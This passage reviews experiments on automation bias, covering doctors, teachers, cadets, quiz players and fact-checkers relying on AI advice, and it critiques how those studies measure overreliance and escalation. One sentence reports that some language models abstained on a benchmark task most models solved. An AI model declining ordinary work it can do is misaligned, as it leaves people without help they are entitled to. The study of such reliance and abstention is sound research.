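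Doctors disagreed with the copilot less often when they could see its suggestions. Judging by the size of that drop, they accepted about 28% of the wrong suggestions they would otherwise have disagreed with, and about half of the right ones. They seem to have been partly able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, though these figures are as uncertain as the counts used to calculate them. The comparison is also imperfect because seeing a suggestion can change what the doctor asks next, and so what the copilot hears and suggests.

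### Telling assisted notes from unassisted ones

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for overreliance among real patients. Their trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot, some with help from staff. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist spent about 15 seconds reading the report before seeing the patient. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it.

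Tao and colleagues tested whether the specialists were adopting the chatbot's conclusions. They took 576 clinical notes from assisted consultations and 300 from unassisted ones, trained a classifier on two-thirds of the notes to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on the rest. If doctors were copying from the chatbot's reports, the classifier should have been able to recognise the assisted notes.

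The classifier scored an F1 of 0.57 (*P* = 0.81). F1 combines *precision* (the share of notes labelled as assisted that were assisted) with *recall* (the share of assisted notes that the classifier found). About 66% of the notes were assisted, so flipping a coin would also give an F1 of about 0.57. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

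The result counts against wholesale copying, which would probably have left recognisable wording in many notes. But the trial made copying difficult by showing the report only on the patient's phone. A doctor who read "gastritis" there and accepted it would have typed the diagnosis in her own words, so her note would have looked like any other note about gastritis.

The test also compares the two sets of notes as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a given patient's diagnosis was right. If the chatbot is wrong about one patient in 20 and the doctor always follows it, 19 of the 20 notes may be unchanged, and the other is a normal note for someone with a different disease. Tao and colleagues also found no significant difference in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments, but the number of tests stays the same when a doctor orders the wrong test instead of the right one.

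It is also unclear how much copying the classifier could have detected. It was trained on fewer than 600 notes from a trial that covered 24 specialties. Researchers could measure its sensitivity by pasting text from the reports into different shares of the unassisted notes and finding the smallest share at which it detects the copying.

A separate comparison found that the chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of assisted cases. Most of the rest had no diagnosis in the notes, so where a specialist wrote one, it agreed with the chatbot's in more than 90% of cases. That could mean the chatbot was usually right or that the specialists usually deferred to it. The control patients never used the chatbot, so there is no equivalent of the hidden copilot to help decide which.

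The shorter consultations suggest that the specialists did rely on the reports, perhaps in place of some of their own questions. This may be a sensible use of a good summary. But if the chatbot missed a symptom and the specialist therefore didn't ask about it, the specialist would make an omission error that the note would not show.

### Why live trials rarely reveal automation bias

Automation bias changes the outcome only when a doctor who would have been right alone follows an AI that is wrong. Suppose a chatbot misdiagnoses 5% of patients, doctors alone would have diagnosed half of those patients correctly, and they follow the chatbot in 30% of the cases they would have got right. The bias then causes a wrong diagnosis in 0.75% of patients, which would be about five of the 691 who used Tao's chatbot on their own.

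Five extra errors would be hard to detect among the errors doctors already make. If doctors misdiagnose 10% of patients without AI, a trial would need about 26,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10.75%. Even a trial that large could miss the bias, because the chatbot's good advice might prevent more errors than its bad advice caused, lowering the overall error rate.

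Researchers also have to know the right diagnosis. In a clinic, it may emerge months later or never, and the only record is often the doctor's own note, which the AI may have influenced. The copilot simulation could look for overreliance without planted errors because the answers were known and the cases were hard enough that the copilot got more than a third of them wrong.

A live trial could adapt the hidden copilot design. Control patients would also use the chatbot, but their doctors would not see its report. Independent experts could then review the cases where the chatbot and the doctor disagreed, along with a sample of those where they agreed, to check whether doctors made the same mistakes as the chatbot more often when they could see its report. The researchers would sometimes know the correct diagnosis when a patient's own doctor had missed it, so they would need to decide in advance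 when to disclose it.

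## The same advice labelled as coming from an AI or a person

People follow bad advice from other people as well as from machines, so researchers need a human adviser for comparison before they can attribute an experiment's results to a bias toward automation. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes a task in which participants used scanning results to pick out a terrorist from several people. Almost nobody who decided without advice chose person C. When participants were told that an AI had identified C, 35% chose C, and they explained that they trusted AI and believed it made no mistakes. The advice clearly changed their answers, but the same advice from a person, such as a security guard, might have persuaded just as many.

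Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same advice and randomly telling some people that it comes from an AI and others that it comes from a person. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people recruited online to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI for some participants and from humans for the others. Half of the predictions were wrong, and these give three rates to compare:

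- Participants gave the same wrong answer as the AI on 17.9 of 40 faces, or 45%.
- Participants gave the same wrong answer as the humans on 16.7 of 40 faces, or 42%.
- People without guidance would have been wrong on about 33% of faces, since Pearson and colleagues put unaided accuracy at 67%.

Wrong guidance from the AI therefore raised errors by about 12 percentage points, and the same guidance from humans raised them by about 9. The unaided figure comes from different people in an earlier study, so both increases are rough estimates. Only the three-point difference could be due to the AI label, and over all 80 faces, participants did not agree with the AI significantly more often than with the humans. A study with only AI guidance might have reported the whole 45% as automation bias.

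Pearson and colleagues nonetheless suggest that AI guidance may be "uniquely placed to engender biases in humans". Among participants with AI guidance, those who felt more positive about AI were worse at telling the faces apart, while trust in humans showed no such link to performance among those with human guidance. This is weak evidence for the claim, because it is only a correlation and the two questionnaires measure different things.

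Earlier research found that people can give advice either less or more weight when it is labelled as coming from an AI. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes *algorithm aversion*, in which people discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still outperforms the human alternative. It also describes *algorithm appreciation*, in which lay people give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. The trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues is an example of algorithm appreciation, because only the AI's advice significantly swayed players.

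The label also changes more than whether the adviser is an AI or a person. Someone who believes that AI is more accurate than her colleagues has a good reason to follow it more often, and she may hesitate to overrule a colleague out of politeness. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, address both problems in an experiment with 372 Danish primary care physicians. The physicians make decisions about urinary tract infections before and after seeing a diagnostic signal, which appears either as an AI prediction or as the result of a common dipstick test, with the same accuracy in both cases. For a clinic choosing between an AI and the test it already uses, this comparison is more useful than one with a human adviser.

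Comparing how teachers respond to AI and human advisers is important when a school is choosing how to reduce the number of wrong marks that get past them. If teachers defer to AI in particular, it makes sense to warn them about AI. If they would defer to anyone, more time or clearer evidence will probably help more. A school that only wants to count the wrong marks doesn't need the comparison, because every error counts, whoever the teachers think made it.

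### Greek teachers correcting a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found that the AI label mattered for only one kind of mistake. In the preregistered experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece each reviewed one piece of student work in their own subject. The work had five parts, and a checklist showed which were right. It came with a suggested mark of 5/10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI grading system, and the teachers then gave their own marks.

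The suggested mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw a checklist with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8/10 and the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw only one right answer, so the fair mark was 2/10 and the suggestion was too lenient. Goulas and colleagues measured the *grading fairness gap*, the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who kept the suggested mark had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

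| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues report a 22% larger gap for harsh marks under the AI label. They get this figure by dividing the adjusted difference of 0.30 by the average gap under the colleague label. The raw averages differ by 0.20, or 14%.

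Both figures are small compared with the errors that teachers left uncorrected when they thought a colleague had set the harsh mark. Those teachers still ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark, although the checklist practically gave them the answer. The AI label accounts for between an eighth and a fifth of the AI group's distance from the fair mark. No group marked the work without a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the rest came from following the suggestion. Some teachers may have disagreed that each part was worth two points.

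Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one researcher's university, states that the AI label made correction substantially less likely. The average gap doesn't show this, because a difference of 0.3 could mean that an extra 10% of teachers left the harsh mark at 5 instead of raising it to 8, or that every teacher raised it by slightly less. A second reviewer could catch the unchanged marks in the first case, but in the second, nearly all the marks would have changed and would look checked.

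The finding of "no difference" for lenient marks is uncertain, because the interval (−0.63 to 0.41) includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks when they analysed both together. The separate estimates alone would not establish this, because they differ by 0.41 and the standard error of that difference would be about 0.28 if they were independent.

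Teachers were also further from the fair mark when the suggestion was too lenient than when it was too harsh, whichever label it had. They were furthest from it, on average, when a lenient mark was attributed to a colleague. Goulas and colleagues kept the suggested mark at 5/10 and changed the number of right answers, so the two scenarios differ in the quality of the student's work as well as in the direction of the error. Teachers may have been reluctant to give anyone 2/10. An experiment that kept the work the same and varied the suggested mark would separate that reluctance from the effect of a lenient suggestion.

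### Why a harsh mark might be more persuasive

Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark made the AI seem competent. After marking, teachers rated the grader's ability, responsibility, fairness, intent and understanding. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated them separately and the two ratings overlap.

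This explanation doesn't fit the ratings well. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers considered the AI less able than a colleague in both scenarios, but they take the mediation analysis to show that the AI label raised perceived ability when the mark was harsh. These can't both be true of the same comparison. The order of the questions is also a problem, because teachers who had just left a mark unchanged might have rated the grader highly to justify that decision.

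In an interview with Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou points out that teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh. As in the hotel-review experiment, people's stated trust in an AI was a poor guide to whether they would catch its mistakes.

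Megalokonomou also told Monash Business School that the people one would expect to be the most critical users of AI were the most likely to defer to it. The label's effect on harsh marks was significant among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. But an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if it is the same size in both. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the confidence intervals overlap, so a school shouldn't yet choose its reviewers by age or degree.

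### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied the same question in public-sector decisions about teachers. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

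Their second study repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*, meaning people follow advice when it matches a stereotype and resist it otherwise. The source of the advice again made no significant difference.

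Selective adherence can make decisions unfair even when the algorithm's mistakes are evenly spread. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for ten minority teachers and ten majority teachers, and reviewers accept seven of the predictions about minority teachers but only three of those about majority teachers. The reviewers have followed half of the wrong advice overall, but the minority teachers suffer more than twice as many wrong decisions. If the reviewers would have treated the same advice from a human expert in the same way, a comparison of the two labels would show no difference and would not reveal the unfairness.

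People might also judge minority teachers more harshly without any advice, in which case removing the algorithm wouldn't remove the prejudice. To find out whether the prediction adds to this prejudice or merely fails to correct it, researchers need a group that sees only the other evidence.

The finding about stereotypes is less secure than the one about automation bias. In a third study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested civil servants and again found no automation bias, but this time they also found no selective adherence to advice that matched stereotypes. They ran the study shortly after a Dutch scandal over public authorities' reliance on a discriminatory algorithm, and the scandal may have made the civil servants more careful.

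### Cadets, the public and the choice of denominator

In the aircraft experiment with West Point cadets, labelling the adviser as an AI or a human analyst made no significant difference to how often participants switched their answers. Members of the public switched in 12.1% of rounds with the AI and 11.1% with the human analyst, while cadets switched in 6.5% and 6.1% respectively. The matched public group may have been too small to show a minor effect. Kahn and colleagues note that switching differed significantly between conditions in the full public sample of 9,000.

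Those switching rates combine right and wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues' main result is how often people followed wrong advice from the AI, and they don't report the same figure for the human analyst. They define automation bias as switching from a right answer to a wrong one after AI advice, but some of these people might have switched for a human too.

The cadets responded more than the public to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was said to have "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6% when it was said to be still in testing, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. The advice was wrong equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets gained nothing by paying attention to them. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in a real unit, where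 better-tested systems presumably make fewer mistakes.

The automation bias rates, 3.9% for the cadets and 9.0% for the public, depend heavily on which rounds are counted. The table below divides the same number of errors by different numbers of rounds. The second row assumes that half of the rounds had wrong advice, as the design implies. The third also assumes that first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for the public).

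| Rounds counted | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Those where the advice was wrong | 20 of about 258 (8%) | 143 of about 796 (18%) |
| Those where the advice was wrong and the first answer was right | 20 of about 199 (10%) | 143 of about 414 (35%) |

The first row gives the share of all advised decisions that the AI spoiled. A commander could use it to estimate total errors only if her system was also wrong half of the time. If her system was wrong once in 100 cases, the share would be far smaller even if people behaved in exactly the same way. The second row shows how often people switch to wrong advice when they receive it, and this figure carries over more easily to other error rates.

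The third row comes closest to measuring susceptibility because it estimates how often people abandoned a right first answer. Roughly half of the public's first answers were probably already wrong, and an AI that agreed with them could not have changed them. Excluding those rounds raises the public's rate far more than the cadets' and widens the gap from about twofold to more than threefold. The estimates in this row are the least certain because the practice rounds had no time limit. Kahn and colleagues recorded every first answer, so they could calculate the true figures.

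The denominator causes a worse problem for algorithm aversion, which Kahn and colleagues define as rejecting right advice. They report rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that people rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. They say the analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals suggest that it covers every easier round with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 reported.

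If so, a cadet who correctly said "friendly", heard the AI agree and kept her answer would count as having rejected the AI's advice. The numbers are hard to explain otherwise. The cadets supposedly rejected correct advice in 229 of the roughly 258 rounds where they received it, but judging by their practice scores, they would have been wrong at first in only about 59 of those rounds. Most of the apparent aversion therefore seems to come from people who were right from the start, so the similar rates don't show that cadets and the public are equally reluctant to accept good advice.

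### Differences between the cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets may have made fewer errors because of their military education and exposure to AI, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The two groups differ in many other ways. Of the cadets, 72% were male, compared with 43% of the public, and 59% studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 36% of the public. The cadets attended a selective American academy, while the public came from nine countries.

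The public also took part earlier, in 2022, than the cadets, in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. Their argument is reasonable for the first answer but less so for the decision to switch, which depends on what people expect from an AI. By 2025, many of the cadets had probably used chatbots and seen them make confident mistakes.

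Kahn and colleagues did not adjust for country, and they could not separate the effect of attending West Point from that of taking part three years later. Instructors at the academy could easily test training directly by randomly assigning half of the cadets to take the experiment before a lesson on AI and half to take it afterwards. A difference between the halves could then be attributed to the lesson, though the test wouldn't show whether the benefit lasted until the cadets became officers.

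### Low stakes and unflagged errors

None of these participants faced consequences for a wrong answer. The teachers' marks didn't affect any students, and each completed survey earned a charity €0.50. The participants who judged faces received £5 however well they did, and the cadets received a small course bonus for finishing. People might check more carefully if a mistake could harm someone. But Goulas and colleagues point out that real marking also involves ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue, which could make teachers rely on an AI more. These results could therefore overstate or understate how much people rely on AI at work, and a small difference between labels in a seven-minute survey could grow or disappear in a school that uses the system every day.

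These experiments also tested only commission errors, because every label was attached to advice. Researchers could use the same method to study omission errors by labelling a check that found nothing. They could give teachers a stack of marked scripts containing a few mistakes, and tell some that an AI had looked for errors and found none, others that a colleague had, and the rest that nobody had checked. If teachers missed more mistakes after the AI's check than after the colleague's, the difference would be due to the AI label. If they missed the same number after both checks, but fewer when nobody had checked, they would be relying on the earlier check regardless of who did it.

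## Declining to answer, deferring and escalating

The cadets and the teachers had to decide every case, even when they had no idea what was right. At work, a person in doubt can often ask a colleague. An experiment that forces a choice leaves out this option and can miss some of the harm AI advice does. Suppose a clerk doesn't know whether an insurance claim is valid. Without the AI she guesses wrong, and with it she follows its wrong advice, so in a forced-choice experiment the AI appears to make no difference. If she could pass claims to a supervisor, she might pass this one on when working alone, but decide it herself, wrongly, when the AI gives her an answer.

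### Measuring escalation

Four quantities describe how well someone escalates:

- the escalation rate, which is the share of all cases she passes on
- the share of her would-be errors that she passes on, which should be high
- the share of her would-be correct decisions that she passes on needlessly, which should be low
- the costs, meaning the time and delay of a referral and the harm of an error.

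Suppose the clerk reviews 100 claims with an AI's advice and would decide 80 of them correctly. Her supervisor correctly decides 80% of the claims he receives, whichever they are.

| | Passes on none | Passes on 20 | Passes on 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be errors passed on | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Correct decisions passed on needlessly | 0 of 80 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 34 of 80 (43%) |
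| Errors among the claims she keeps | 20 of 100 (20%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Supervisor's errors | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Team's errors | 20 | 12 | 14 |

When the clerk passes on 50 claims instead of 20, she passes on more of the claims she would have got wrong, and her error rate on the rest falls. But the team makes two more errors, because she would have been right on 26 of the extra 30 claims and the supervisor is right on only 24. Referrals also take time. If each referral counts as 1 and each error as 10, the total is 200 when she passes on nothing, 140 when she passes on 20 claims and 190 when she passes on 50.

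More generally, suppose the clerk would be right on a case with probability *h* and the supervisor with probability *s*, an error does harm *L*, and a referral imposes a burden *k*. Referring the case is worthwhile when (*s* − *h*)*L* is greater than *k*. The clerk's doubt alone doesn't justify a referral, since the supervisor may find the case just as hard.

Computer scientists usually describe a system that can decline cases by its *coverage* (the share of cases it decides) and its error rate on those cases. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that once a declined case goes to another decision-maker, the output of the whole system is what matters. The worse policy would have looked better if judged by the clerk's error rate on the claims she keeps.

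When a person refers a case to someone else, it is hard to tell whether they would have got it wrong, because they don't decide it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids this problem with a language model, GPT-4o, by asking it the same questions twice, first without an option to abstain and then with one. People remember their first answers, so researchers would have to ask them for a provisional answer before each referral instead, which may itself change who escalates.

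The same model can also abstain both usefully and needlessly. In *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), a test of language models on simulated crime investigations, OpenAI's GPT-6 models abstained on shooting cases where every model that answered lost points. Two of them also abstained on a task that most models solved. Each model attempted each kind of task only once, so the pattern is tentative.

### Saying "I don't know" when an AI has an answer

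Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline to answer in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They preregistered four, and the other closely repeated the first. Everyone got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the football team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants, chosen at random, had access to answers from the language model Step 3.5 Flash.

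The researchers chose the questions because this model almost always got them wrong. Participants typed their answers, and two of the researchers classified blanks, "I don't know" and random typing as declining to answer. They counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

| Experiment | AI's answer appeared | Money at stake | Declined: no AI / AI | Correct: no AI / AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
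| 1a | live, on request | no | 36% / 6% | not reported |
| 1b | recorded, on request | no | 44% / 3% | not reported |
| 2 | recorded, on request | no | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2 | recorded, on request | yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3 | recorded, on request | no | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 3 | recorded, on request | yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4 | recorded, automatically | no | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
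| 4 | recorded, automatically | yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Experiment 1b used recorded answers because the live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. The result held, so technical faults don't explain it. The result also held in experiment 4, where participants didn't have to ask for the advice.

With no money at stake, participants without AI answered 27.5% of all questions correctly, including those they declined in the total, and participants with AI answered 9.2% correctly. Averaged across experiments 2 to 4, wrong answers rose from about 45% of questions without AI to about 89% with it. About 26 points of that rise correspond to fewer people declining and 18 to fewer correct answers. A forced-choice experiment would have turned many of the "I don't know" responses into wrong guesses and made the AI look less harmful.

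The 9.2% is about what people would score by copying the recorded answers. Marcoccia and colleagues describe these 18 answers as incorrect, but their own answer key accepts one of them, that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green. Another is that the football team wears white with dark blue trim, and the key accepts "white". Someone who copied everything would therefore score between 6% and 11%, depending on how much of the football answer they repeated.

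### Confidence and money

Participants in experiment 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, their average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing, since people without AI declined only 17% of the questions in this experiment. The share declined returned to 32% in experiment 3, which did not ask for confidence ratings.

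Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that AI makes people more confident without changing their threshold. For example, someone who answers whenever she feels more than 50% sure will stop declining if the AI raises her confidence from 30% to 76%. The researchers could test the two explanations by checking whether people with AI still decline less often than equally confident people without it. The difference matters for safeguards, because a reminder that "I don't know" is acceptable might raise the threshold but would do little for someone who is sure of a wrong answer.

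In the conditions with money at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering pays on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. By this rule, a participant who declined all six questions would have broken even. The average participant with AI lost between 36 and 39 cents, and the average participant without it lost between 3 and 7 cents.

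The money helped a little. With it, participants asked for the AI's answer on 4.93 questions instead of 5.44 in experiment 2, and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in experiment 3. They were also correct more often, even in experiment 4, where they always saw the AI's answer and so must have overridden it more often.

The researchers preregistered a prediction that money would make people decline more and that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments supported this prediction. However, the researchers tested for a difference in percentage points, and people with AI declined so rarely that there was little room for the effect to shrink. In experiment 3, money raised declining from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. The two increases are similar in percentage points, but the rate with AI more than quadrupled.

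### What follows when the AI is wrong by design

The experiments show that people can adopt an AI's wrong answer when they would otherwise have answered correctly or sensibly said "I don't know". They don't show that AI makes people less accurate in general, because the questions came from the small set that the AI in the experiments gets wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right on five of the six questions when Marcoccia and colleagues tried them.

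That also weakens the argument that participants couldn't have been delegating sensibly when they declined to answer less often. They didn't know that the AI was almost always wrong. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on films has good reason to accept an answer about a uniform. She is wrong to expect the AI to be as reliable on this question as on others, but that doesn't mean she has stopped caring whether she knows the answer.

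Capraro told IBM's news site, IBM Think, that the behaviour looked "more like outsourcing the judgment altogether" than like taking a second opinion. But the experiments had no comparison group with a human adviser. According to the IBM article, the paper had not been peer reviewed, and the experiments tested no safeguards, such as labels showing the AI's uncertainty.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested correct as well as incorrect advice. In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting answer that a little thought shows to be wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions determined whether it gave the right answer. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points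 lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even after errors.

If those two effects stayed the same at every error rate, the chatbot would improve overall accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Shaw and Nave call the pattern of adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". It persisted under time pressure, and also when participants were paid for correct answers and given feedback on each one. The pattern was stronger in people who trusted AI more and in those who scored lower on fluid intelligence. These experiments are better evidence of insufficient checking than the film quiz, because participants could have worked out the answers themselves. But as Marcoccia and colleagues point out, Shaw and Nave didn't measure whether people declined to answer.

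### From a quiz to a referral at work

Abstaining in a quiz is only a proxy for escalating at work. When a participant declined a film question, it went to nobody else, so the experiments could not measure whether the final decision improved. The participant also gave up only the chance of a 10-cent gain. An employee who refers a case uses up a colleague's time and may look incompetent, but also shares the blame if the decision turns out badly. These pressures could make escalating at work rarer or more common than abstaining in a quiz.

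Neither research team measured referral to a colleague or supervisor. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents Shaw and Nave's findings as significant for anyone managing people, but a manager would need different evidence to know whether AI stops her staff from asking for help. Measuring referral requires a real second person, a record of what the first would have decided, and a realistic wait for the reply. It also matters whether the second person sees the AI's advice, because if both people follow the same wrong answer, the referral causes a delay without preventing the error.

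*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite decision, whether to let an AI act alone, in a setting closer to a real team. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams, each with two AI teammates per round. On some questions, an AI could answer for its team without anyone seeing the answer first, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Players could mute an AI, but it then stayed muted for the rest of the game.

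Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting the AIs than they would have by leaving them active. The teams gained 79% of what they could have gained with perfect foresight, although 73% of their muting decisions came later than ideal. Late muting isn't clearly a mistake, because a team that can't reverse its decision has good reason to wait for more evidence.

On other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from both AIs, and then chose a final answer. They failed to use correct advice (under-reliance) more often than they followed wrong advice. When one AI agreed with their wrong first answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%.

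### Handing uncertain cases from a machine to a person

Escalation can also run from the machine to a person. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, work out which cases an AI should decide and which it should hand over. Their preregistered experiment asked people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, with 35 cents for each correct judgement and a chance to win $20. The method has five steps:

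1. They convert the AI's output into a reliable probability. They measured how strongly GPT-4o favoured "true" over "false" for each statement, grouped statements with similar scores, and replaced each score with the share of the group that was true. An assessment of 0.8 then means that 80% of such statements are true.
2. They show people the assessment, *x*, and measure how often they are right at each level. This gives a curve, *V*(*x*). In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each.
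3. They compare the curve with the AI alone. If the AI always picks the likelier answer, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger.
4. They give each level to whoever does better. At *x* = 0.5, people were right 62% of the time and the AI 50%. People did better between 0.33 and 0.69, so the AI hands over those statements and decides the rest.
5. They weight each level by how often it occurs, which predicts the accuracy of the whole system.

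Designers can also use the shape of the curve to decide how much to tell people about the cases they receive. Suppose half of those cases have an assessment of 0.4 and half 0.6. The designers could show each number or show 0.5 for all of them. If the curve bends upwards at both ends, as this one roughly does, showing each number is at least as good as showing the average. But this curve is nearly flat in the range where people decide, so showing each number should add little.

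The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, people shown 0.7 are assumed to do equally well whether the AI rated every such statement 0.7 or rated half of them 0.5 and half 0.9. To test the predictions, Agarwal and colleagues recruited new participants in September 2024. Each participant worked under all five policies in the table. The last column averages human time over all statements, including those the AI decided.

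| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People decide everything with the AI's assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything with one of three signals, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
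| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

Deciding every case alone, the AI would score 73.3%. The first policy beat both the AI alone and people alone, an example of synergy. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases, because showing people the AI's assessment of the cases they received added only 0.2 points, which was not significant.

The gain also took a lot of human time. The first policy was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full automation but used 20 seconds per statement, or about 21 minutes for each additional correct answer. Whether the gain is worth that time depends on how serious an error would be.

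The predictions were mostly close, but people without AI did better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements on which the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people, a small violation of the assumption. The effect could be larger in a field where the same cases are easy for both people and AI.

### Why people used the AI too little and still worked less

When the AI was confident, people would have done better by copying it. For example, those who saw an assessment of 0.24 in the traffic-light condition would have been right 76% of the time if they had always answered "false", but were right 73% of the time. They gave too much weight to their own evidence. Of the statements that participants in the first stage called definitely false, 29% were true.

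Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. They did not preregister that analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines the two kinds of evidence in the same way. In an earlier study, by contrast, professional radiologists gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate themselves.

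People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI rated it 0.5. Deciding how much effort to make is separate from deciding whether to follow the AI, so a person can skip a search because the AI sounds sure and still prefer her own hunch to its assessment. The reduced effort did little damage overall. It lowered the accuracy of people's own judgement by an estimated 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated below 0.25, and made almost no difference on the rest.

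The fact-checkers relied on the AI too little, while the film quiz participants relied on it too much. One possible reason is that the fact-checkers saw a probability, knew it was calibrated and got feedback after every statement, whereas the quiz participants saw a fluent sentence with no sign of how reliable it was. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to test this.

### Confident mistakes and better models

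If an AI escalates only its low-confidence cases, nobody reviews its high-confidence mistakes. Among statements it rates 0.95 likely to be true, one in 20 is false. Leaving these cases unreviewed was the right choice in this experiment, because people overturned more of the AI's correct high-confidence answers than its wrong ones. But the calculation treats every error as equally bad, so a company that used such estimates to decide which approvals its product should stop requesting would first have to weigh rare, serious errors separately.

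The best division also changes with the model. Agarwal and colleagues kept their curve of human accuracy and replaced GPT-4o's assessments with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model with web access. On a sample of 5,000 statements, the share handed to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the predicted gain over full automation fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. If people saw Sol's assessment and decided every case themselves, predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, compared with 86.4% for Sol alone.

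No participants worked with Sol, so these figures assume that people would respond to its assessments exactly as they did to GPT-4o's. The researchers also examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the answer key and found that the key was wrong or ambiguous on 12. If the same proportion holds for all such disagreements, Sol was marked wrong against a doubtful label on about 8% of all statements, so a predicted gain of 0.4 points is too small to show that people still add anything.

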